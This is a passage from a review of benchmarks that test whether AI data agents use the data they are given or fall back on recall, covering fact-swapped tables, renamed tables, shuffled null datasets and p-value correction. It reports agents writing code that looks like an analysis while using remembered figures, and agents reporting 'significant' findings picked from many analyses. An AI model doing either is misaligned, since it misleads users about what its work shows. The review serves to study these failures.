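A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers often test methods for discovering causes by checking whether they can recover a known graph, and many take their graphs from bnlearn, a public collection. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether GPT-4 could reconstruct these graphs without any data. They gave it the name of a graph, sometimes with part of its contents, and asked for the rest. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing items and false ones.

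When GPT-4 had only a graph's name and its list of variables, it drew every arrow correctly in the small graphs Asia, Cancer and Earthquake. It may not have recalled them, though, because some of the arrows are easy to guess. In the Earthquake graph, for example, burglaries and earthquakes set off an alarm. GPT-4 could also list every variable in two larger medical graphs, Child and Alarm, from the name alone. This is stronger evidence of recall, because a model can't work out from general medical knowledge which variables somebody chose to include or what they called them.

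Srivastava and colleagues repeated the tests on four graphs published after GPT-4's training data ended. When they gave GPT-4 all the variables and asked for the missing arrows, it scored 0 on every graph, however many arrows they had already supplied. But when they built the graph step by step, starting from a few variables and asking GPT-4 what each one affects, it reached an F1 of 0.60 on a graph of COVID-19 in the lungs and 0.56 on one about Alzheimer's disease. It still had no data and can't have memorised graphs that didn't exist yet, so background knowledge is the obvious explanation for these scores. The zeros evidently didn't mean that GPT-4 lacked all knowledge of the subject.

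### When a probe fails

We know little about the statistical power of recall tests, meaning how often they detect a memory that exists. Bordt and colleagues make this point about their own tests and give an example. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 replied that it didn't know the column names of FICO, a credit dataset that people must register to download, but it produced them when the prompt included suitable examples.

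Giving a model part of the answer can also make it do worse. GPT-4 listed all the variables in the Child graph when given only the graph's name, but when Srivastava and colleagues supplied a quarter of the variables, its F1 for the rest was 0.11. Testing with only the second prompt would have shown little sign that GPT-4 had memorized the variables.

Results from the multiple-choice questions depend just as much on their design. When Silvestri and Silvestri hid half the columns of the credit dataset instead of a fifth, Qwen-32B's accuracy on completion questions fell from 81% to 28%. In the first version of their study, no model could reliably pick out the real row in an existence question, and they concluded that the models "do not remember data, but they remember meaning". When they later revised the questions and tested a larger model, Llama-70B, it chose the real row 52% of the time on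 Adult and 42% on Titanic.

Different probes can also give conflicting results for the same dataset. Silvestri and Silvestri found no sign that Llama-70B knew the Diabetes dataset, but Bordt and colleagues had found that Llama 3 70B could continue its opening rows. Silvestri and Silvestri therefore say that their framework can detect contamination but cannot rule it out.

### Asking the question without the files

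The more practical test for a data agent is to ask it the usual question and withhold the files. The agent's score without them is the no-data baseline. Nie, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) ran this test on three existing benchmarks for *DSGym*, their collection of data-science tasks. Accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData (questions about statistics and causes), 44.4% on DiscoveryBench (questions that ask for scientific findings) and 86.8% on DAEval (short data-analysis questions). These seem to be relative falls, in which case agents kept about 60%, 56% and 13% of their scores without the data.

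One QRData question asks whether the variable `smoke` is numerical or categorical. An agent used background knowledge to answer "categorical" from the name alone.

The other question is which group in an acupuncture trial had more patients free of pain after 24 hours. The agent searched for the file and didn't find it, but it recognised the trial from an introductory statistics textbook. It then wrote a program containing the figures it remembered, 10 of 43 treated patients and 2 of 46 in the control group, and calculated the percentages. Guessing would give the right group half the time, but the specific figures point to recall. The program also looks like an analysis, although it never read any data.

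Nie and colleagues wanted to remove questions from their collection that models could answer without the data files. They first discarded faulty questions, such as those with two identical answer options, and then ran five leading models on the rest without the files. If at least three models answered a question correctly, they called it shortcut-solvable and left it out.

This majority rule doesn't distinguish between recall, background knowledge and guessing. Suppose all five models guess independently on a question with three options. The probability that at least three are right is

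(10 × 4 + 5 × 2 + 1) / 3⁵ = 51/243 ≈ 21%

A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, so the filter will throw out some multiple-choice questions that do require the data. It will also keep a question that two of the five models have memorized.

On QRData, every model that Nie and colleagues tested scored lower after the filtering, by up to about 21% in relative terms, and small open models lost the most. They interpret this as a sign that part of the earlier accuracy didn't depend on the data. That may be right, but questions that models can answer unaided are probably also easier than average, so removing them would lower the score of even an agent that always reads the file.

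Some benchmarks are harder to answer without the data. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested seven data agents that could access the data and were told to compute their answers from it. But GPT-5.5 answered 54% of tasks without using any tool, and GPT-5.4 did so on 24%. Across all seven agents, answers were right in 7% of runs where the agent didn't look at the data and 44% of runs where it did. The agents chose when to skip the data, so part of this gap may reflect differences in task difficulty.

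At the other extreme, agents running on Claude models answered 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells with 95% accuracy when given the data and 83% without it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) took these questions from a biology benchmark in October 2026. The 12-point difference does not mean that the data mattered for only 12% of the answers.

Zhang and Li checked this with a stricter measure. They gave the same agents versions of the files in which the evidence for the answer was missing or reversed. They counted a correct answer on the original data only if the agent also responded to both changes. When the evidence was missing, it had to change its answer or say that the question couldn't be answered from the data, and when the evidence was reversed, it had to give the new correct answer. By this measure, 41% of the answers came from the data.

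That is less than half of the headline accuracy but far more than 12%. Since 83 and 41 add up to more than 100, the agents must have followed the data on some questions that they could also answer without it. So an agent that can answer a question without the file doesn't necessarily ignore the file when it has it.

Some correct answers in the study came from ruling out the alternatives rather than from direct evidence or simple recall. Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, then asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. One agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", because the data still contained evidence against the other options.

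## Replacing facts and names inside a table

Testers can change the facts in a file or replace its names with invented ones to see whether an agent follows the file it is given.

### Swapping facts in a football database

Wang and Liu swapped facts in a football database that is part of ContraTable, their June 2026 benchmark, which pairs a real database with an altered copy. The real database comes from public football transfer files and covers more than 37,000 players and 400 clubs.

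The one-to-one swaps move values along a chain, so Japan might get Paris as its capital, France might get Lima, and so on, with no country keeping its own. Dates and heights change only slightly, and transfers and match events do not change. Because the links between tables are intact, a query written for the original database also runs on the copy.

Wang and Liu then prepared 214 question templates and filled in each one once for each database. The resulting pairs fall into three levels:

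- Level 1 (61 pairs) requires reading one cell in one table, sometimes with a simple calculation such as working out an age.
- Level 2 (79 pairs) requires following links between tables, for instance from a player to the country of citizenship and then to a fact about that country.
- Level 3 (74 pairs) requires working out which rows matter before reading them, for instance by finding a player's last transfer before a certain date.

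A program computed the reference answers from whichever database the question was about. The models didn't know which database they had, but the prompt instructed them to use only the supplied tables. Here are the results for five of the ten models, in percent correct on the original and then on the altered database:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
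| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy fell by 0, 10.13 and 18.92 points at the three levels, a net loss of 0, 8 and 14 questions. At the first level, where the answer was in a single cell, the model reported it even if it contradicted a well-known fact, so its errors at the other two levels don't come from a general refusal to accept odd values. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge more often as the reasoning gets harder.

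The other models fit that conclusion less well. GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten whose gap grows at both steps, and six of the others have their largest gap at level 2. Wang and Liu point out that weak models had few correct level 3 answers to lose, but this can't explain the small level 3 gap of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which scored 94.6% at that level and lost only four questions. Even if it gained no correct answers, McNemar's test would give a *p* of 0.125, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

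We also don't know how many of the errors were original-answer errors, because Wang and Liu didn't count them. They read the explanations that models gave when a prediction changed, and found that many relied on real-world knowledge instead of the values in the table. That's better evidence of intruding knowledge than the drop in accuracy, but they didn't quantify it. They also didn't measure a no-data baseline, so we don't know which of the original facts each model knew. They plan to add both measurements.

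There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to data agents. The models couldn't run SQL. Their prompts contained excerpts of the tables, which always included the rows needed for the answer and a sample of other rows. GPT-4o judged each answer together with its explanation, so a model could lose credit for a correct answer if the explanation was faulty. The models were also small or inexpensive.

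An agent that writes a correct query gets the altered value back regardless of what it believes. But an agent can still put a remembered fact into the query. For example, an agent asked for players from the country whose capital is Paris might filter on `country = 'France'` without looking up the capital, and the query would return the wrong players.

### Invented names in tables that need cleaning

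Invented names can take away needed information as well as familiarity, as the example of *American Ultra* showed. CoRE, the protocol that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to keep these two effects apart. It tests data cleaning, in which a model receives a table containing errors and returns corrections. There are four versions of each table:

- The original table comes from a public cleaning benchmark.
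- The fresh table has real records from outside the benchmark, with the same kinds of errors.
- The word-name table replaces real names with invented ones made of English words, and identifiers with random numbers.
- The syllable-name table uses meaningless syllables, so that the film *Taken* becomes "Drikel Jouiou".

The original, word-name and syllable-name tables have the same rows, the same error positions and the same values for anything non-identifying, such as a film's year. A lower score on the word-name table than on the original therefore reflects the new names, and a further drop on the syllable-name table suggests that English spelling was helping the agent. Scores on the fresh table are less comparable because its records may be easier or harder to clean.

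Yang and colleagues also grade errors by how much evidence for the repair is left in the input:

| Grade | What the input still contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1, locally reversible | Everything needed for the repair, once the intended format is known | "San Francisco CA" in the city column, with the state column empty |
| R2, constrained | Candidates or regularities that narrow the choice | Three possible years for one film |
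| R3, underdetermined | No source for the missing value | The random identifier of an invented film |

A model that reads the table perfectly will still fail on an R3 error, because the tester has made the task impossible. If the tester pools the three grades, these failures look like evidence that the model depends on memory.

The film table contains both problems in the same rows. It combines records from two websites, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, and in 190 rows it has the Rotten Tomatoes form of a value where the reference has the IMDb form. Instead of an IMDb identifier, such a row has a piece of a web address based on the title. Instead of a year, it has three consecutive years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired the following numbers of cells, out of 190:

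| Column | Original | Fresh | Word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 78 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Year | 173 | 183 | 35 | 25 |

The zeros for identifiers were inevitable, but the 78 correct repairs on the original table show that the model knew many real identifiers, since it couldn't have worked them out from the titles.

Accuracy on the years falls from 91% with real names to 18% with word names and 13% with syllable names, even though the cell contains the same three candidates whatever the film is called. The other three commercial models, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1-Sol, also drop, from 171 to 176 correct years on the original table to between 24 and 48 on the renamed ones.

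With invented films, DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have still used the candidate years in the cell, but it switched to a rule that happened to be bad. It mostly chose the first year, while the middle year is correct in 167 of the 190 rows. It got only 35 or 25 rows right, and picking at random would have given about 63. On the original table it got 173 right (91%), so in at least six rows it correctly chose a year other than the middle one, presumably because it recognised the film. The prompt didn't specify which candidate to prefer, and someone who had never heard of the film might have done no better. But the fall does show that the 91% depended on recognising the films.

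The hospital table shows a similar result. Nearly all its errors replace a letter or digit with an x, and the model has to restore the original. For the columns that name or locate a hospital, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 was 0.88 on the original table, 0.50 with word names and 0.16 with syllable names. But its F1 for finding the damaged cells was still 0.73 with syllable names, so it often detected errors it couldn't correct.

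GPT-6.1-Sol did much better, with an F1 of 0.62 on the syllable names. Yang and colleagues built those names from only 24 syllables, all of which occur in every batch of rows, so a careful reader could restore 95 of the damaged names with certainty. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, while the other commercial models restored 8 to 12. Because the names don't exist outside the test, this is good evidence that GPT-6.1-Sol used patterns in the supplied rows. It also shows that missing information alone doesn't explain the other models' low scores.

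Larger models can score higher on the original benchmark without getting better at unfamiliar data. Among the Qwen2.5 models, F1 on the original hospital table rises from 0.22 at 7 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion and 0.55 at 32 billion. On the syllable names, the same models score 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03.

As a control, Yang and colleagues used a table of craft beers whose errors all belong to grade R1. Seven of the eight models did not do significantly worse with syllable names than with real ones. Qwen3.8-Max did significantly worse, repairing 122 of 127 city names in the original table but only 82 with syllable names, so even a purely mechanical repair can depend on recognising that "San Francisco" is a city.

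In all these tests the model was given 20 rows at a time, each about a different hospital, film or brewery, so it couldn't copy a value from another record of the same subject, as a data agent usually can. Yang and colleagues also tried TabClean, a system that has DeepSeek-V4-Pro write a cleaning program for the whole table. On the hospital table, where records repeat, its F1 was at least 0.96 whichever names were used. On the film table it was never above 0.03, because the missing identifiers and credits aren't anywhere in the table. TabClean also had 150 labelled rows to learn from, so it's hard to say how much of its success came from writing a program. Still, renaming seems to do little harm when the evidence is in the data and the system can search all of it.

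### Background knowledge or remembered rows?

To check whether the models had memorised the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues gave them a row completion test whose prompt contained a table's header and ten consecutive rows. They then discarded every cell that simple patterns could predict, such as a value that usually follows the previous one.

Before this screening, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 47% of the hospital table's values that weren't already in the relevant column of the prompt. After screening, it got 3 of 144 (2%), and the best result for any model on any table was 32 of 375 (8.5%). On the beer table, many replies named another real beer from the right brewery instead of the next one in the file, which suggests the models were using background knowledge.

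Yang and colleagues conclude that they have no positive evidence of row memory in the models they probed. They probed only one of the four commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and tests of this kind can miss memories that exist. But all four commercial models scored higher on the fresh hospitals and films than on the originals. If they had memorised the benchmark, we'd expect them to score lower on the fresh records, unless those records happened to be easier.

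### Are the wrong answers remembered ones?

MemoReason measures how common original-answer errors are, whereas ContraTable and CoRE's renamed tables give no count of them. Tighidet and colleagues published it in September 2026, and it uses the introductions of Wikipedia articles rather than tables. It has 100 texts, each with 12 questions and ten fictional versions in which all the names, numbers and dates are new. Rules keep each version coherent, so if a text reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the replacement numbers must also add up.

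All nine models scored lower on the fictional texts, losing between 1.34 points (Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it) and 5.31 points (OLMo-3-7B-Think). Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the text, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models had a statistically significant loss.

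Tighidet and colleagues then measured the Shortcut Rate, which is how often a wrong answer on a fictional text matched the answer for the real text. The rate was between 1.0% and 3.2% for reasoning questions, so they reject the idea that models mostly skip the reasoning and repeat a stored answer.

These rates appear to understate the share of errors that match remembered answers. In a follow-up test, Tighidet and colleagues describe averaging the rate over all questions and counting a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. The main figures appear to be calculated the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 41 errors on questions that only required finding a stated fact, and its rate there is 1.0%, although a single match among 41 errors would already be 2.4%. If so, its rate of 2.0% on the 300 reasoning questions could mean anything from 6 to about 60 matches among 325 errors, or 2%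 to 19%. By the same reasoning, no other model's share exceeds 19%. Remembered answers could therefore be a sizeable minority of the errors, but most of the errors must have another cause.

The follow-up test kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, to check whether the models had rarely repeated real answers because the invented names didn't remind them of any. Four models still repeated the real answers only about 2% to 3% of the time. Familiar names seem to help a model reason about a text in some way that doesn't involve copying the answer, but Tighidet and colleagues leave open how.

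Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. In most cases accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of them were replaced, and rose slightly beyond that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.88% with 80% replaced and 92.30% with everything replaced. A half-changed text makes false claims about things in the model's training data, whereas a fully changed one is only about invented things. The recovery was less than one percentage point for every model, and the researchers don't claim it is significant. If the effect is real, though, a database like ContraTable, which keeps the names of players and clubs but changes the facts about them, is a harder test than one in which everything is invented.

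More reasoning didn't specifically help with unfamiliar names. Tighidet and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its accuracy on the fictional texts was 87.65%, 89.90% and 88.31%, respectively, and the gap between real and fictional texts was 3.10, 4.35 and 4.36 points. The changes in the gap weren't significant, so extra effort may not widen the gap, but there is no sign that it closes it.

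Other studies disagree about how general this familiarity effect is. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names with pseudonyms across several standard benchmarks and found that Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average, while the much weaker Teuken-7B lost 2.3. But *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning about rules with exceptions, found no reliable difference between made-up and real names when the logical structure stayed the same. Changing made-up names to real ones lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 0.634 to 0.590 and raised Gemma-4-MoE's from 0.522 to 0.540. One possible reason is that knowing what a name refers to doesn't help with a puzzle whose rules are all in the prompt.

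### Following the data or correcting it

When a model replaces a value in the table with a fact it knows, ContraTable's graders count that as an error. In data cleaning, however, the same kind of replacement may be correct. If a hospital's city reads "Birminghxm", we want the model to use its knowledge of place names to correct it.

Yang and colleagues tested this conflict with films that the models knew. They gave each film the wrong director and treated that director as correct, so that *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed, now had Stanley Kubrick. The standard prompt asked the model to clean the table and leave correct cells alone. Another prompt explicitly gave evidence in the table priority over knowledge of the world. The counts show how many directors each model changed back to the real one:

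| Model | Standard prompt | Table has priority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 of 55 | 35 of 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

When the films had syllable names instead, the models sometimes changed the director, but never to the real one. The familiar titles had therefore led the models to restore the real directors.

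It's debatable whether the high counts under the standard prompt are failures. A person who was asked to clean a film table and found Kubrick credited with *Taken* would probably correct it too. The counts under the explicit prompt are more clearly failures, because the rewriting violates an instruction. That instruction eliminated the rewriting for GPT-6.1-Sol and cut it sharply for the other commercial models, but had little effect on the two Qwen2.5 models. How often models rewrite also depends on the kind of fact. Under the standard prompt, no model restored more than 14% of reassigned cities, for either hospitals or breweries.

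These rates are far higher than MemoReason's, probably in large part because the tasks differ. Tighidet and colleagues told models to answer only from the text, while a model asked to clean data has reason to look for mistakes.

This is a problem for testers who alter values, because changing the answer to a question about famous facts often takes a change so large that it looks like an error. In `climate`, lowering Moscow's January temperature by two degrees is plausible but leaves Yakutsk as the answer. Swapping the two cities' temperatures makes the answer Moscow, but a good analyst would suspect that someone had mixed up the rows. An agent that answers "Moscow, although these two rows look swapped" has read the data carefully, and a grader needs a way to give it credit. An agent that answers "Yakutsk" without comment may have ignored the data, or may have read them and decided to correct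 them. Testers can reduce the ambiguity by stating in the prompt that the data are hypothetical and take priority. They can also use data the agent has no expectations about, such as a fictional company's sales, but then they are no longer testing whether it resists its background knowledge.

Gu and colleagues take the reference answer from the repaired table, so an agent has to notice an implausible value and refuse to use it. When the repair restores the original value, the original answer is correct, and an agent that recalled it without opening the file would get full marks. On a schema-preserving shift, the same behaviour would count as an original-answer error.

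The reference values can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the hospital benchmark places Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in Jefferson County, Alabama, although its city, Sheffield, is in Colbert County. Three commercial models corrected some of these cells and lost credit for it. A spreadsheet seems to have garbled the reference values in Rayyan, a table of biomedical articles, turning the date 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced "Mar-22" with the journal number 0003-3022, which matches the article's PubMed record, but got no credit because the reference has "22-Mar". Of the 461 repairs TabClean got credit for, 434 reproduced the garbled date format.

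Some tasks require a model to accept a false premise while still using its background knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. When the prompt contradicted their background knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions about causes. Some errors came from ignoring the new premise and others from following it too literally. A similar problem arises when an altered table omits a fact needed to answer the question.

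Agents can also rely too much on the data they receive. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, took questions that a model could answer correctly on its own and replaced the right answer in the tool's output with a plausible wrong one. On average, the 14 models they tested adopted the wrong answer 56.4% of the time when it came from a web search and 33.5% when it came from running code. All 14 could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered search results. The result with rewritten film directors therefore doesn't show that models generally favor what they memorized over the data they are given.

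This matters for data agents because they see a table only through the output of their tools. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (September 2026), Tao and Yin left the source tables intact but altered what the tools returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. On 34 numerical tasks in one agent framework, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 100% to 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 100% to 68%. The tables were small and invented, so background knowledge couldn't have exposed the error, and the agents had to go back to the rows to find it.

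When only the first output was wrong, letting Claude Haiku 4.5 start over raised its success rate on 118 tasks from 89% to 100%. But in experiments where later outputs could be wrong too, Tao and Yin found that in 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked the data again and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned altered data.

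## Removing or reversing the pattern in a dataset

Some questions are about a pattern across many rows of a dataset. To find out whether seasonal temperature gaps grow with latitude, for example, an agent has to compare many cities, choose a statistical method and judge whether the pattern is strong enough to justify a yes. But the pattern is well known, so the agent could also say yes without analyzing the data. Testers can catch this by removing the pattern from the data or replacing it with a different one.

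### Shuffling every column

Rewolinski and colleagues use null datasets to test whether an agent's "yes" depends on a real pattern. They took 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark based on published studies, each with a yes-or-no research question. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, analyses the data and answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The test has four steps:

1. Shuffle each column independently to make a null dataset.
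2. Make five harmless changes to both the real and the null dataset. These are adding irrelevant columns, replacing column names with codes, permuting the names while leaving their descriptions correct, and opening the question with a claim that the answer is yes or that it is no.
3. Run the agent 20 times with each change, which gives 100 answers on real data and 100 on null data.
4. Apply two checks to the answers.

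The Yes check tests whether the average answer on real data is reliably above 50. Rewolinski and colleagues draw 10,000 random resamples of the 100 answers and count how many have an average of 50 or less. The dataset passes if fewer than 5% do.

The Overlap check measures how similar the answers on real and null data are. Rewolinski and colleagues smooth each set of answers into a density curve and calculate the area that lies under both curves:

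OVL = ∫ min(*f*_real(*x*), *f*_null(*x*)) d*x*, for *x* from 0 to 100

This overlap coefficient (OVL) is 0 if the two sets of answers are completely separate and 1 if they have the same distribution. A dataset passes if its OVL is below 0.2. If an answer is equally likely to have come from real or null data, the best possible guesser would be wrong about its source OVL/2 of the time, or 10% at the threshold.

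| Question | Mean, null data | Mean, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do soccer players with darker skin get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
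| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? (`caschools`) | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
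| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

The results for the top five questions are good evidence that the answers depended on the data. Shuffling the columns left the research question essentially the same, so an agent that simply recalled the published finding would have said yes both times. But for the question about instructors' beauty, the average answer fell from 69.9 to 7.2 when the columns were shuffled. Recoding the column names made little difference, as the type of harmless change explained only about 2.5% of the variation in answers.

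The `caschools` dataset, about schools in California, is harder to interpret. Its average of 55.8 passes the Yes check, with a *p* of 0.0016, but its overlap of 0.280 is too high. The imaginary guesser would be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 5% for mortgages, where the average answer is about the same. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the positive answer may not be grounded in the data. But the average rose by about 39 points from null to real data, more than the 24 points for mortgages, so the agent clearly responded to the data. The overlap is high largely because the agent's answers on the real data varied so much, with a standard deviation of 19.9. It might be more accurate to say that separate runs disagreed about what the data showed. The question leaves open whether to adjust for other differences between schools, such as family income, so careful analysts might disagree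 too.

The paper's abstract and results section seem to count unsupported conclusions differently. The abstract reports six datasets where a positive conclusion is not well supported. The results section identifies only one, `caschools`, where the agent leaned towards yes but failed a check. The agent failed both checks on the other five, but its average answer on them was no, so it hadn't drawn a positive conclusion overall. The abstract's count makes sense as a warning to someone who runs the agent once, because every dataset got a yes from at least one run.

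An agent can fail both checks without making a mistake. The right answer on null data is no, so if the right answer on the real data is also no, the two sets of answers should overlap. The agent may have read the data correctly in these five cases, but it could also have recalled a published result. For example, several papers had already disputed the claim about hurricane names.

An agent may also answer "no" on a null dataset because the data look broken. The dataset on affairs includes people's ages and how long they have been married, so shuffling can produce a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future tests use null datasets that keep realistic relations among the other columns.

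### Why a "no" on null data isn't enough

An agent can pass both checks with a bad analysis. Suppose that schools with small classes also have richer students, and that family income is the only reason for their better results. An agent that ignores income will find a relation between class size and results in the real data. Shuffling removes that relation, so the agent will correctly report none. Passing both checks therefore shows that the agent can detect a pattern, but not that it has interpreted the pattern correctly.

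A pattern can also be too weak to matter. Rewolinski and colleagues made datasets in which the real predictors explained exactly 1% of the variation in the outcome. When they used these instead of the shuffled data, the soccer and mortgage questions no longer passed, because the agent already leaned towards yes with a 1% pattern.

Answering yes on a null dataset doesn't prove recall either. On one shuffled version of the affairs data, the agent ran two tests and got *p*-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a relation, but it reported that the data supported the claim and answered 80. On the shuffled data about children's choices, it tried several models and found no effect of age, but answered 70 because several sites differed significantly in one of the models (smallest *p* about 0.006). In both cases the agent read the supplied values but misjudged them.

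Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, studied what happens when an agent searches through many analyses and reports the best one. They simulated datasets for an employment programme that had 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test planned in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%.

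Trying many analyses can produce such high rates without any recall. The data had nine outcomes, each measured twice. If these 18 measurements were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. An agent that also tries different subgroups and control variables has more chances to find a significant result. In a related simulation, the programs that agents had settled on gave significant results on only 4.1% to 5.9% of fresh datasets with no effect. The programs were therefore statistically sound, and the false positives came from choosing among them after seeing the results.

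Gunsilius and colleagues then repeated the test on real data from three published experiments, about a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. They removed any treatment effect by shuffling who had received the treatment in two of the studies and inventing a treatment in the third. This leaves the relations among the other columns intact, so it avoids the impossible rows that shuffling every column can create. To make the studies hard to recognise, they also renamed every variable, changed the years and removed identifying names. A search of the logs from 24,542 sessions found no mention of the studies' authors or titles. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 97.1% of 102 datasets.

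Agents can be restarted without any memory of what they did before, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the *p*-values. Suppose an agent has chosen an analysis and reported a *p*-value, *p*. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's original program, unchanged, on each one. A sample counts as favourable if the program's *p*-value is no higher than *p*. They then start the agent afresh on each sample and record whether it chooses the same analysis. If it does so on a share *a*₁ of the favourable samples and *a*₀ of the others, the corrected value is

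*p*_corrected = *p* · *a*₁ / (*p* · *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *a*₀)

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, *a*₁ equals *a*₀ and the *p*-value stays the same. If the agent chooses an analysis mostly when it looks significant, the *p*-value rises.

For example, they gave GPT-6-Luna the data from a famous 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The agent found that employment had increased, with a *p* of 0.0252. In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable samples (12.6%) and on 133 of 1,850 others (7.2%). The corrected value is

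0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043

On the three altered studies, the corrected test cut false positives from 97.1% to 5.9%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test gave a significant result 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment planned in advance.

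The method assumes that the agent's program works correctly and that the agent describes its analysis honestly. It measures only whether the choice of analysis depends on the results, so an agent that always copied the published analysis from memory would need no correction.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's choices on the minimum-wage data hardly depended on the results, but it mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore disguised the variable names, scales, years and proper nouns and repeated the test. Sonnet was still only 1.01 times as likely to choose the analysis on favourable samples as it was overall, where 1 means no dependence. So recognising the study doesn't seem to explain why it hadn't picked the most significant result. Sonnet had explicitly declined to do so, on the grounds that choosing the smallest of about 30 *p*-values would overstate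 the evidence.

### Fungi that fruit in spring

A null dataset, which has the familiar pattern removed, can expose an agent that reports the pattern anyway. A dataset with the pattern reversed is a harder test, because the agent has to report something it would normally consider false.

In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) built such a dataset from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of plants and animals with the date and location. They altered the dates, locations and other details of 800 observations but left the photographs unchanged.

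| Known pattern | Pattern after the change | How they changed the data |
|---|---|---|
| Birds move north in spring | No seasonal movement | Put birds near their species' average latitude in every month |
| Fungi fruit in autumn | Fungi peak in spring | Moved 70% of fungi to March–May |
| More species near the equator | Fewer species near the equator | Deleted 60% of observations within 30° of the equator |
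| Large mammals have wide ranges | Mammals have narrow ranges and insects wide ones | Drew new latitudes for both |
| Plants peak in spring and summer | Plants peak in winter | Moved 65% of plants to November–February |

The data were used to test DiscoPER, a system in which a language model looks for patterns without being told what to look for. The model proposes a hypothesis and writes a program to test it. The system accepts the hypothesis only if the effect is large enough and statistically significant in both the data used to develop the program and a separate set that the program can use only once.

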